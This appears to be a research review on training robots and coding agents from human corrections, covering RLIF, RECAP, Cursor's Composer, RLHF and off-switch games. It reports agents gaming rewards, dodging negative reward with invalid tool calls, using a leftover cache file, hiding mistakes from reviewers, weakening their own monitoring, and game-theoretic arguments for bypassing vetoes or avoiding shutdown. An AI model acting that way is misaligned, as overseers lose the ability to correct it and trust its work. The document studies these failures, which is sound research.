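With weak correctors, HG-DAgger did worse than cloning without any corrections, while RLIF far outperformed the correctors themselves. RLIF lost this advantage when interventions came at random times, so the useful information from a weak corrector was when they chose to intervene. When the best walker was the corrector, random timing hardly mattered, probably because its actions were worth learning from at any moment.

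A person then supervised a real arm that had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. Touching the control device counted as an intervention. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, the arm reached 100% success in 20 minutes, including resets and computation. It also learned to unfold a cloth, reaching 95% success after seven rounds of practice.

### Judging well while acting badly

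The simulated correctors used one policy to act and a separate value estimate to judge the robot. A corrector stepped in 95% of the time when the value estimate rated its action clearly higher than the robot's, and 5% of the time otherwise. In the walker results above, the value estimate was always at the 110% level, so even the "20% expert", which walked badly, was extremely good at recognising bad walking.

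Luo and colleagues also tried weaker judges on the walker:

| Corrector's walking skill | Judge at 10% | Judge at 60% | Judge at 110% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110% | 79 | 86 | 109 |
| About 20% | 34 | 67 | 103 |

A weak walker with an excellent judge did better than an excellent walker with a weak judge, although results for the second pairing varied widely between runs. When both were weak, RLIF scored 34, less than cloning scored without corrections. The simulations therefore show how much a learner can gain if people judge better than they act, but they do not show that people actually judge better than they act.

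The theory behind RLIF makes a similar assumption. Luo and colleagues show that the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

min(V* − V_judge, V* − V_corrector) + δε/(1 − γ).

V*, V_corrector and V_judge are the expected total rewards of the best policy, the corrector, and the policy the corrector uses as a standard for judging. In the last term, δ is how much worse an action must be before the person objects, ε measures how often the learner's actions differ from those of the corrector or the standard, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. The bound for DAgger is the same except that its first part is always V* − V_corrector. If the best policy earns 100, the corrector 20 and the standard 95, the first part is 80 for DAgger and 5 for RLIF.

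The theorem assumes that the person is more likely than not to step in when the robot's action falls short by more than δ, and more likely than not to stay out otherwise. It also assumes that the person wouldn't object to their own way of doing the task. This second assumption is unlikely to hold for someone who judges far better than they act, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

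### How good are people's corrections?

People tend to wait until progress stalls before they intervene, so RLIF may penalise a harmless step. When Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise training on two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. The peg test also used at most 12,000 steps, since the arm received ten commands a second for no more than 20 minutes. The different results may therefore be due to the tasks or the supervisors. An expert user supervised the peg test and may have timed the interventions better.

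The corrective actions were often poor too. In the earlier study of eight people, all familiar with remote control, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections, depending on the person. After a typical corrective action, the task would take about three times as many steps to finish as after the best action, compared with about twice as many for full demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than when they began.

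Some of this may reflect a different approach rather than a lack of skill. A person may grasp an object from the left while the robot is learning to grasp it from the right. Either grasp could work, but a robot that copies both could end up with an inconsistent mixture of the two.

### Letting the outcome decide

Amin and colleagues' method, RECAP, uses corrections but adds an estimate of how well the task is going:

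1. People label each attempt as a success or failure. Every step then gets a reward of −1, and a failed attempt gets a large penalty at the end.
2. A neural network called a value function learns to predict the remaining reward from the camera images and the instruction. In a successful run, this is minus the number of steps left.
3. The system calculates the advantage of a stretch of actions, which is how much better it went than expected. If 100 steps remained and 50 steps later only 30 remain, the robot has saved 20 steps, so the advantage is +20.
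4. The policy trains on all the data, with the label "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input. When the robot works, it always receives the positive label.

The robot can therefore learn from bad actions without repeating them, because it associates them with the negative label.

Amin and colleagues make an exception for human corrections, which they always label positive, whatever the value function predicts. They say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but acknowledge that in practice experts don't. Taking over disrupts the task, the quality of corrections varies, and people can't easily improve details such as the robot's overall speed. They therefore rely on corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot actions it might not find by itself, and the robot refines the rest through its own practice.

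The final policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except folding varied laundry, and one made espresso for 13 hours straight. But corrections weren't always necessary. Two rounds of practice without them increased the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50%. In another test, the robot often left a T-shirt's collar face down, but after two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. Each round of box assembly used 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. Since the robot trained on both kinds of attempt together, the result doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

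Even in the tests without corrections, people had to decide whether the robot had folded each item properly. They needed to recognise a well-folded shirt, but not to fold one with a robot's grippers.

### When the takeover starts badly

Labelling every correction positive is riskier when the robot is hard to control. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator wears a virtual-reality headset and controls a humanoid robot by moving their own body and hands. The operator can't properly feel what the robot touches, and takes over when the robot is already close to failing. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull a hand back before they make progress. The policy trained with HG-DAgger copied these movements and did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone.

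ROVE splits each takeover into an adaptation stage, when the operator is getting used to the robot's position, and a recovery stage. It puts the penalty for failure at the end of the adaptation stage instead of at the moment of takeover. ROVE therefore penalizes the operator's fumbling along with the robot's mistake, whereas RECAP would label the fumbling positive.

ROVE also makes the value function optimistic. Suppose that from the same position, half the recorded attempts finish in 20 steps and half take 100. An ordinary value function would predict the average, −60. If better outcomes count nine times as much as worse ones, the prediction rises to −28. Slow attempts fall well short of that prediction, while fast ones still beat it. The prediction stays within what some attempt has achieved, so the robot aims only for results that have been shown to be possible.

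Over three rounds, success at erasing a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80%, and success at putting bread in a toaster rose from 56.7% to 86.7%. The value function also learned from videos of people doing the tasks with their own hands. In one recorded run, a version trained without them gave too high a value to a half-erased whiteboard.

### Trusting part of a correction

A correction can be more reliable in some respects than in others. BEE predicts how a person would correct each action and how much those corrections would vary in each direction. When people corrected a robot arm plugging in a phone charger, the spread was about three times as large for the most variable joint as for the most consistent one. For each direction, BEE divides the squared distance from the predicted correction by the square of the spread, then adds up the results. A deviation of the same size therefore counts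 about nine times as much in the most consistent joint as in the most variable one. Reinforcement learning can improve the action freely as long as the total stays below a limit.

Across three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time. A method that used people's corrections in place of the robot's proposals reached 57.5%, and one with no specific way to use corrections reached 42.1%. In the hardest task, hanging up a bag of snacks, the original policy never succeeded and BEE reached 85%. *BEE* also tested a version that trained directly on the raw corrections, which did much worse on this task. However, consistent corrections can still be wrong. If an operator always held the charger at the same wrong angle, BEE would keep the robot close to those corrections.

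Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, gives a small bonus to the person's actions instead of penalising the step before the person takes over. The bonus encourages the robot to explore what the person tried, while a separate reward for completing the task determines what it finally learns. An ordinary learner would pass the bonus back to the steps before the takeover, and so learn to make the mistakes that led to it. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping a second value estimate without the bonus and using only that one to estimate the value of future steps. The bonus also matters less as people intervene less often.

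In one task, two robot arms had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 trials, while a method combining cloning and reinforcement learning never did. The person had to take over 17 times with Q-OIL and 36 times with the other method. In tests with simulated correctors, copying methods such as HG-DAgger did nearly as well as Q-OIL when the corrector was perfect. Q-OIL's advantage was largest with the weakest correctors.

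These methods treat corrections very differently, but the newer ones all have another source of information about success:

| Method | What it does with a correction | How it knows whether the task succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies it | It doesn't |
| RLIF | Penalises the step before | Only from the timing of interventions |
| RECAP | Labels it positive | People judge each attempt |
| ROVE | Penalises the clumsy start and rates the rest by progress | Each attempt has a success or failure label |
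| BEE | Follows it most closely where corrections agree | The operator presses a button, or a camera checks the result |
| Q-OIL | Adds a small bonus | A task reward, in one case from an image classifier |

This makes the premise less demanding, because the person doesn't have to notice each bad action as it happens. It is enough that someone or something can recognise a good result, as almost anyone can with a phone charger.

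### Are a coding agent's mistakes easy to notice?

*PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that software maintainers fix with those that coding agents find in the same kind of software. People mostly fixed visible failures and mismatches between the software's behavior and its description. Agents more often found logical errors that made the software behave in subtly wrong ways, which can happen even when a program runs and passes its tests. People did better on bugs that appear only in a particular environment, which made up 10.8% of their finds and 4.7% of the agents'.

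About 85% of the agents' findings were valid bugs, but *PROBE* estimates that more than two-thirds of these would remain unfixed for at least ten years at the maintainers' current pace. The maintainers may have been able to find these bugs but had more important work to do. Still, the difference in type suggests that people notice some kinds of mistake much more readily than others.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested agents on known bugs in proposed code changes. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change went into the main code, and people had found the other half only afterwards. Claude Opus 5, allowed five findings per change, caught 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second, or 71.9% overall. The comparable human figure is 50%, but that follows from how the researchers chose the bugs and doesn't measure how well people review code.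 The 64.2% is more informative because it shows that an agent could catch most of the bugs that reviewers had missed.

People and the agent together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. The human reviewers contributed the bugs that the agent missed, which were roughly one in five of those the reviewers found. Agents also did worse on large industrial codebases, where people may know things that aren't in the code. But the benchmark can include only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it can't measure how many everyone missed.

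*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that having people review agents' code is a dead end because reviewers are good at finding surface problems but unreliable with deep logical errors, and can't keep up with the amount of code agents write. It concludes that agents should take over the reviewing. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Developers adopted only 16.6% of agents' suggestions, a significantly lower share than for people's suggestions, and the adopted agent suggestions were associated with larger increases in the code's size and complexity. Human reviewers also needed 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-written code than for human-written code, possibly because it had more faults or was harder to understand.

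These figures make it doubtful that RLIF's premise holds for code in general, though none of them directly measures how often a less skilled reviewer catches a more skilled agent's mistakes. The premise probably holds when a web page fails to load, and much less often when a calculation is slightly wrong.

Training on people's objections could also make their later objections less useful. Suppose an agent makes 20 visible mistakes and 10 hidden ones in every 100 tasks, and a reviewer notices 80% of the visible ones and 10% of the hidden ones. The reviewer catches 17 of the 30 mistakes. If training then removes all the visible mistakes, the reviewer catches only 1 of the 10 that remain and can do little to improve the agent further.

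### Thanks for work that failed

A user who can't see a mistake may even reward it. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models every night on the attempts from that day that a judge had accepted. The first experiments used a simulated online shop, where the simulated user knew whether each purchase was right. When the true outcome determined which attempts were accepted, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score rose to 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14.

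Kongsilp then tried a separate model that judged each attempt from the user's reaction, without seeing the agent's work. With simulated users who reacted more like real people, three of five models collapsed after the first night. Each of those three had trained on one to three attempts where the user gave up but thanked the agent for trying, which the judge misclassified as approval.

An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misread polite complaints and users giving up as success 1.0% of the time, down from 15.8%. Four of five models scored 53–60 after two weeks, close to the 63 achieved with the true outcome. But clear verdicts were rare, so each model learned from only about two attempts a day. By day 60, these four models had fallen to 9–22. It isn't clear why, because most of the models that learned from even fewer attempts in an earlier experiment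 had kept their gains for two weeks.

The judge was much less useful in a customer-service test, where the simulated customer could see the conversation but not the company's database. Customers sincerely thanked the agent for bookings and refunds that it had got wrong. The judge read these reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. When the larger model learned from these reactions, its success rate fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. Training on the true outcome also lowered its success rate, to 13%, so bad feedback wasn't the only problem. The difference was clearest on airline tasks, where models that learned from the true outcome ended at 35% and those that learned from customers' reactions averaged 2%.

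The experiments used very small models and simulated users, and the customer-service test had only three runs of each kind. The customers were also limited by being unable to see the result, not by being less skilled than the agent. But a developer who can't tell whether a script is correct is in much the same position. If the agent reports removing 4,000 duplicate customers, the developer may thank it without knowing that some of the records belonged to relatives who shared an email address.

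Kongsilp concludes that a system should learn from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result. The agent can sometimes make checking possible, for example by showing the developer pairs of records that it plans to merge. The developer might notice that two people have the same email address but different first names, which takes no skill at writing scripts. With 4,000 pairs, however, the developer will look at only a few, and if the agent chooses which ones, the developer is still relying on its judgement.

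## Does training on corrections teach the task, or teach the agent to avoid being corrected?

When people object less to an agent after training, the agent may be doing better work, doing less work, or making its mistakes harder to see. A training method may encourage any of these, depending on how it uses each correction.

### Copying, penalising and discarding

Methods that copy corrections, such as HG-DAgger, give the agent no reason to avoid them. The training loss measures only how closely the policy matches the person's actions, so a run without any takeovers scores no better than a run with ten. Copying can still reinforce mistakes nobody noticed. Sirius, for instance, treats most of the robot's uncorrected steps as mildly approved and trains on them. But the method doesn't make the robot try out different mistakes and keep the ones people miss.

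Reinforcement learning can do exactly that, because it works by trial and error. RLIF's only reward is a penalty of 1 just before each intervention. Suppose an engineer trains a coding agent by the same rule, and the agent has three ways to handle the duplicate customers. The chances of an objection are invented:

| What the agent does | Chance of an objection | Average reward, penalty only | Average reward, with +1 for accepted work |
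|---|---|---|---|
| Merges records and lists every merger | 20% | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Merges records and reports only the total | 5% | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Does nothing | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With penalties alone, the best policy is to do nothing, as long as the developer tolerates idleness. If the developer objected to an idle agent more than 20% of the time, even listing every merger would be better than doing nothing. That may be why RLIF worked for inserting the peg, since a supervisor who wants the peg inserted will eventually take over from an arm that doesn't move.

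If the agent is rewarded for accepted work, it no longer gains by doing nothing, but it then does best by reporting only the total, because the developer sees fewer of its mistakes. Removing that advantage too would require a reward that depends on whether the agent merged the right records.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a real reward of this kind. Tab is a model in Cursor's code editor that suggests the developer's next edit. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the developer accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model should offer one only when p is above 25%. Without the 0.75 for acceptance, a suggestion could never earn more than 0, and the model would do best to make no suggestions.

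The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of work, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model seems to have dropped mostly suggestions they would have rejected.

Engineers can also leave some runs out of training. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* lets a person exclude stretches that no correction could have saved, which creates no bad incentive when the robot only copies. But when an agent learns from rewards, leaving a run out has much the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a task with an 80% chance of success averages a reward of 0.6, while one with a 30% chance averages −0.4. The agent therefore does better on the harder task if its run is left out.

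A discarded run doesn't teach the agent anything directly. But training makes failed attempts less likely, and the probabilities of all the agent's options must add up to 1, so some of the probability that failed attempts lose can go to discarded runs.

### How Composer avoided difficult tasks

Something like this happened with Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor trains Composer partly on real users' reactions because users are hard to simulate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from real use, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version that Cursor is about to update.

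Cursor originally discarded every training example with an invalid tool call. Its model Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because these never brought a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the training data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate, but rewards like those in the example above could produce them without any planning by the model.

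A subtler problem arose because part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward the agent always benefited from asking more questions, so it edited less and less. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing.

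Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. Training on their reactions raised the measure of how often the agent's edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and made responses 10.3% faster. The gains in edits and messages are modest, and both could occur without the agent getting better at the task. Edits would stay more often if the agent avoided risky ones, and users would complain less if its mistakes were ones they couldn't see.

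Jackson and colleagues argue that a model finds it harder to get away with cheating in live use than in a simulation, where cheating just raises its score. Real users want the work done, so each trick helps Cursor find a fault in its reward. But this only works if somebody notices the trick. The customers in Kongsilp's experiments thanked the agent for bookings it had got wrong, so their reactions would never have exposed the problem.

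Discarding has caused trouble elsewhere too. Some developers leave out runs that exceed the maximum length. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites one team that found this made outputs grow too quickly, as one would expect if a run that is going badly isn't penalized once it becomes too long. Other teams had mixed results. In small tests, Cursor saw no benefit from leaving out the long runs, and it keeps them.

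For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a more precise kind of correction. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls an unavailable tool and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake hardly affects the reward for the whole run. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the faulty turn, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to act as it would have with the hint. The model learns by copying its hinted behavior, so this training adds no reward for going uncorrected.

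But Cursor still uses a reward for the whole run, and the model still finds ways around the intended task. In one exercise, Cursor removed features from a codebase and had the model rebuild them. The model recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file. Cursor caught this with monitoring agents.

### The hand in front of the camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had already met this problem with a simulated robot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they had people compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour. A neural network learned to predict which clip people would prefer, using the same kind of exponential formula as Jeon and colleagues, and its estimates became the agent's reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

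Another robot, which had to grasp an object, learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The robot could learn this behavior without any concept of the person watching, because people preferred clips that looked like grasping, and putting a hand in the right part of the picture was presumably easier to learn than a real grasp.

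Christiano and colleagues also found that people have to give feedback throughout training. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. New comparisons can correct a reward model that no longer fits what the agent is doing. They wouldn't have exposed the false grasp, though, because it fooled the people making the comparisons.

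Developers later trained language models in this way and called it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it made models more correct or only more convincing. Some of the models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program.

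| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong work accepted before RLHF | Wrong work accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, people's judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The judges spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so they weren't trying less hard. After RLHF, the question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a judge wrote.

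When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the problem seems to come more from the reward than from reinforcement learning. These models had only 7 billion parameters, and the judges had little time, but the problem has since reappeared with agents, as in Kongsilp's customer-service test.

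The white lines worked because depth was the only thing people had trouble judging. A code reviewer may need a different aid for each kind of hidden mistake, such as a list of the merged customers for one and a test with unusual dates for another.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

Theorists have looked for learners that have no incentive to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and someone then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work earns at most about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would still prefer it to fetch boxes.

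Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a period when someone else chooses the robot's actions, and not as part of the task. A learner is safely interruptible if it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on a small detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate the value of an action from its immediate reward and what comes next, but they calculate the second part differently:

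- **Q-learning:** reward + γ × value of the *best* next action
- **Sarsa:** reward + γ × value of the next action *actually taken*

Suppose a person shuts the robot down just after it goes outside. Q-learning still bases the value of going outside on the best action available there, which is carrying a box. Sarsa bases it on the forced shutdown, so going outside gets a lower value. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

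The proofs for these two algorithms assume that the robot has a finite number of situations to learn about and can get from any of them to any other. They also require the stop button to fail some of the time, though less often as training goes on, so that the robot can learn what would have happened without the interruption. An engineer might reasonably refuse to build such a button for a robot that can hurt someone.

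Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is already correct. Their robot has no reason to avoid interruptions, but it learns nothing about its goal from them. RLIF, by contrast, puts interruptions into the reward, so even Q-learning would learn to avoid them. Q-OIL is a compromise, because it uses takeovers mainly to guide exploration.

Deleting the interrupted runs doesn't help either. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce its own bias, as Cursor later found with broken tool calls. They also leave open whether engineers can easily make policy-search methods safely interruptible. The policy-gradient training that Cursor uses for Tab and Composer 2 is a policy-search method, so the proofs don't apply to it.

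### When is a veto worth accepting?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the off switch as a source of information. In its model, the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide.

Suppose the plan is worth +2 to the person with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0:

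- If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6.
- If a perfect supervisor can veto the plan, it is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, because the supervisor stops only the bad plan.
- If the supervisor makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, it is 0.9 × 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 2 = 1.2.

The robot should therefore let a perfect supervisor decide, but bypass the unreliable one. In this example, it should stop deferring once the supervisor's error rate exceeds 10%, which is also the chance that the plan is bad. A less confident robot would defer to a less reliable supervisor. If the plan had only a 60% chance of being good, acting alone would be worth 0.4 and asking the same unreliable supervisor would be worth 0.6.

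Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if it thinks its plan could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the plan's value, deferring is guaranteed to be best only when the person is perfectly rational. They don't think a robot should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

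An engineer could make a robot defer more by making it less certain of what the person wants, but the robot would also be less useful, especially if it has many options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the model and describes the opposite danger, a robot that is too certain of what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

A related objection is the "problem of fully updated deference". A robot becomes more certain as it learns about the person. Once it has learned all it can, a veto gives it no new information, so it has no reason to accept one. With the payoffs above, a robot would stop accepting the unreliable supervisor's vetoes once it was more than 70% sure of its plan. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but if it has misunderstood the person, it will reject vetoes that would have prevented a mistake.

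Even a perfectly rational supervisor may lack information. If the agent has found a recent backup of the customer database that the developer doesn't know about, the developer may sensibly veto a script that the agent has good reason to run. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models such differences in knowledge and shows that an agent helping a rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. The agent could mention the backup, but it may not always be able to pass on everything it knows in a form that the developer has time to check.

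Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about the person's wishes only from the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and decide for itself. The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, which training on corrections doesn't guarantee. The game is therefore more useful for understanding incentives than for predicting what a particular coding agent will do.

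Engineers can also build a switch that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends stop and override mechanisms that the agent can't tamper with and that operate outside its reasoning. These should let people slow, pause or isolate an agent as well as shut it down. If they work as intended, the agent can't prevent a shutdown, but it may still be able to hide the reasons people would have to shut it down.

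An agent that carries on after a correction isn't necessarily avoiding it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six language models by interrupting them during web tasks to add to, revise or withdraw a request. The models often continued with out-of-date assumptions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, for reasons that are still unexplained.

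### When the agent can predict its supervisor

The warehouse robot learns only that going outside brings less reward. A language model can also represent the person who interrupts it. It has learned from a lot of text about how people check each other's work, and the session history may show what this developer reads and skips. In the SWE-Together study, people could hardly distinguish a language model playing a developer from the real one. Robots can also model their supervisors, as MILE's does, but engineers built that model specifically to interpret interventions.

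Wen and colleagues suggest that their programming model may have learned to predict the tests people would write, because its wrong programs passed tests it had never seen in training. More simply, the model could have learned to pass simple tests without predicting what people would write. The researchers had rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and the judges also tended to write simple tests.

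Predictions about the supervisor can help an agent decide when to ask for help, as they did for Guo and colleagues' web agent, but they also make penalties less effective. Suppose a shortcut adds 0.2 to the agent's reward and an objection subtracts 1. The developer reads half the agent's proposals and objects to every shortcut in them. If the agent can't tell which half the developer will read, a shortcut gains it 0.2 but loses it 0.5 on average, so it does better to avoid shortcuts. Once it can predict which proposals the developer will read, it will take shortcuts only in the others, so the developer won't see any to object to.

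Checks that the agent can't predict would reduce this advantage. If the developer also read more than one in five of the proposals they would otherwise skip, chosen at random, the expected penalty for a shortcut would again exceed the gain. The developer would still have to recognise the shortcut when reading the proposal.

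## How should control be shared between the person and the agent?

In most of the methods so far, either the person or the machine is in control at any given moment. Under shared autonomy, both influence what happens, so a person can correct the machine without taking over completely. Much of this research aims to help people with disabilities who operate a robot arm with a joystick. They know which object they want, but a joystick makes it hard to control every joint. The arm can move precisely but isn't told which object to reach for.

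### Averaging two commands

Blending, one of the most common forms of shared autonomy, mixes the person's command with the robot's:

executed command = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command.

The robot's share of control, α, ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. The robot predicts the person's goal from how they have steered so far, and α usually rises with its confidence in that prediction. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded from a user study that α should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

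Javdani, Admoni and colleagues acknowledge in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) that blending is simple, quick to compute and often effective. But the system never evaluates the averaged command, and the average of two good commands can be disastrous.

Suppose the laptop is directly in the mug's path, and the mug has to move at least 20 cm to either side to clear it. The person steers 30 cm to the left, while the robot plans to go 30 cm to the right. If α is 0.5, the two commands cancel out and the mug passes over the middle of the laptop. If α is 0.7, the mug passes 12 cm to the right of the middle, which is still above the laptop. The mug clears the laptop only if α is below about 0.17 or above about 0.83, where either the person or the robot has nearly full control.

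Tool calls can't be averaged. If the developer would merge two customer records and the agent would delete one, there is no command halfway between. A program could combine parts of both plans, but the result might be as bad as the mug's path. Suppose the developer would run the script on the live database after making a backup, and the agent would run it on a test copy without a backup. Both plans are safe, but a mixture might run the script on the live database without a backup.

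### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending also does little until the robot has worked out the goal. Javdani and colleagues tested it in a feeding task, where people used a joystick to position a fork above one of three pieces of food. On average, the robot took 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to help, and it helped for only 31% of the time.

Their alternative doesn't wait for a single confident guess. The robot keeps a probability for each possible goal and updates these as the person steers. It then chooses the action a with the lowest expected cost,

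Σ p(goal) × (cost of reaching that goal after action a),

summed over all the goals. If the three pieces of food are equally likely, the robot can still turn the fork to the right angle and move it towards the plate, because that helps with all of them. The person then only has to steer at the end.

To keep the calculation manageable, the robot assumes that any doubt about the goal will disappear after its next action, so it never asks a question or does anything else just to find out what the person wants.

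In an analysis of 22 people, the new method helped them reach the right piece of food more often, faster and with less joystick use than blending did. The joystick could control only two directions at once, so people normally had to switch between three modes, but eight of the 22 never needed to. Participants felt less in control than with blending, yet ranked the new method higher. A fully automatic arm was faster still, but it chose the food itself.

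In an easier task, picking up objects, the new method was again faster than blending, but people did not clearly prefer it. Some found themselves steering against the robot. People may be more willing to give up control when a task is difficult.

A coding agent can use the same strategy. If it isn't sure whether the developer wants to merge the duplicate customer records or delete them, it can first make a backup and list the duplicates, since either plan requires both steps. Unlike the arm, it can then ask the developer which plan they want.

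### Choosing among the robot's own options

A robot can also discard bad actions and choose whichever remaining one is closest to the person's command, instead of averaging. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each action. Suppose passing the laptop on the left is worth 10, passing on the right is worth 9, and going straight over it is worth 0. With a tolerance of 20%, the robot considers only actions worth at least 8, which rules out going straight. If the person pushes the joystick slightly to the left, the robot passes the laptop on the left. A higher tolerance gives the person more freedom but also lets them make more mistakes.

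Staying close to the person's command also helps them steer well. Reddy and colleagues warn that people need to see the effects of their actions, much as Kelly and colleagues found with drivers under DAgger. Reddy's team tested the method with 12 people playing a moon-landing video game and four people flying a real quadcopter. Only the person knew where to land. People and the software performed better together than either did alone, although the studies were small.

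Newer methods let a person steer a policy that has already learned several ways to act. In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) let the person click on an object, sketch a path or push the robot's arm. They used this input to adjust how a diffusion policy produced each motion, leaving the policy itself unchanged.

The simplest method generates a batch of possible motions and picks the one closest to the click or sketch. It can't find a motion that isn't in the batch. An alternative is to pull the motion towards the person's input at each step as the policy refines it from random noise. Wang and colleagues compared these in a simulated block-stacking task, where the person sketched a path to the block they wanted:

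| Method | Right block | Motion succeeded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the closest motion from a batch | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pull towards the sketch throughout | 86% | 15% | 15% |
| Pull towards the sketch for the first half only | 83% | 84% | 67% |

Pulling the motion toward the sketch throughout usually led the robot to the right block, but it produced motions the policy had never learned. When the pull stopped halfway, the sketch still determined which block the robot went for, and the policy controlled how the robot picked it up.

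Wang and colleagues also explain why a constant pull can cause trouble. It roughly adds the policy's preferences to the person's, so a motion can be likely even if the policy would never produce it. Their preferred method multiplies them instead, which rules out any motion that either side gives a probability of zero. Suppose a person sketches a path round the laptop in a hurry, and the line crosses one corner of it. With invented probabilities, the two methods give:

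| Path | Policy | Sketch | Adding | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the laptop | 50% | 30% | 40% | 75% |
| Right of the laptop | 50% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Over the laptop | 0% | 60% | 30% | 0% |

Multiplying treats the sketch as evidence about which safe path the person meant. It also prevents the person from getting the robot to do something outside its training, even when they have a good reason.

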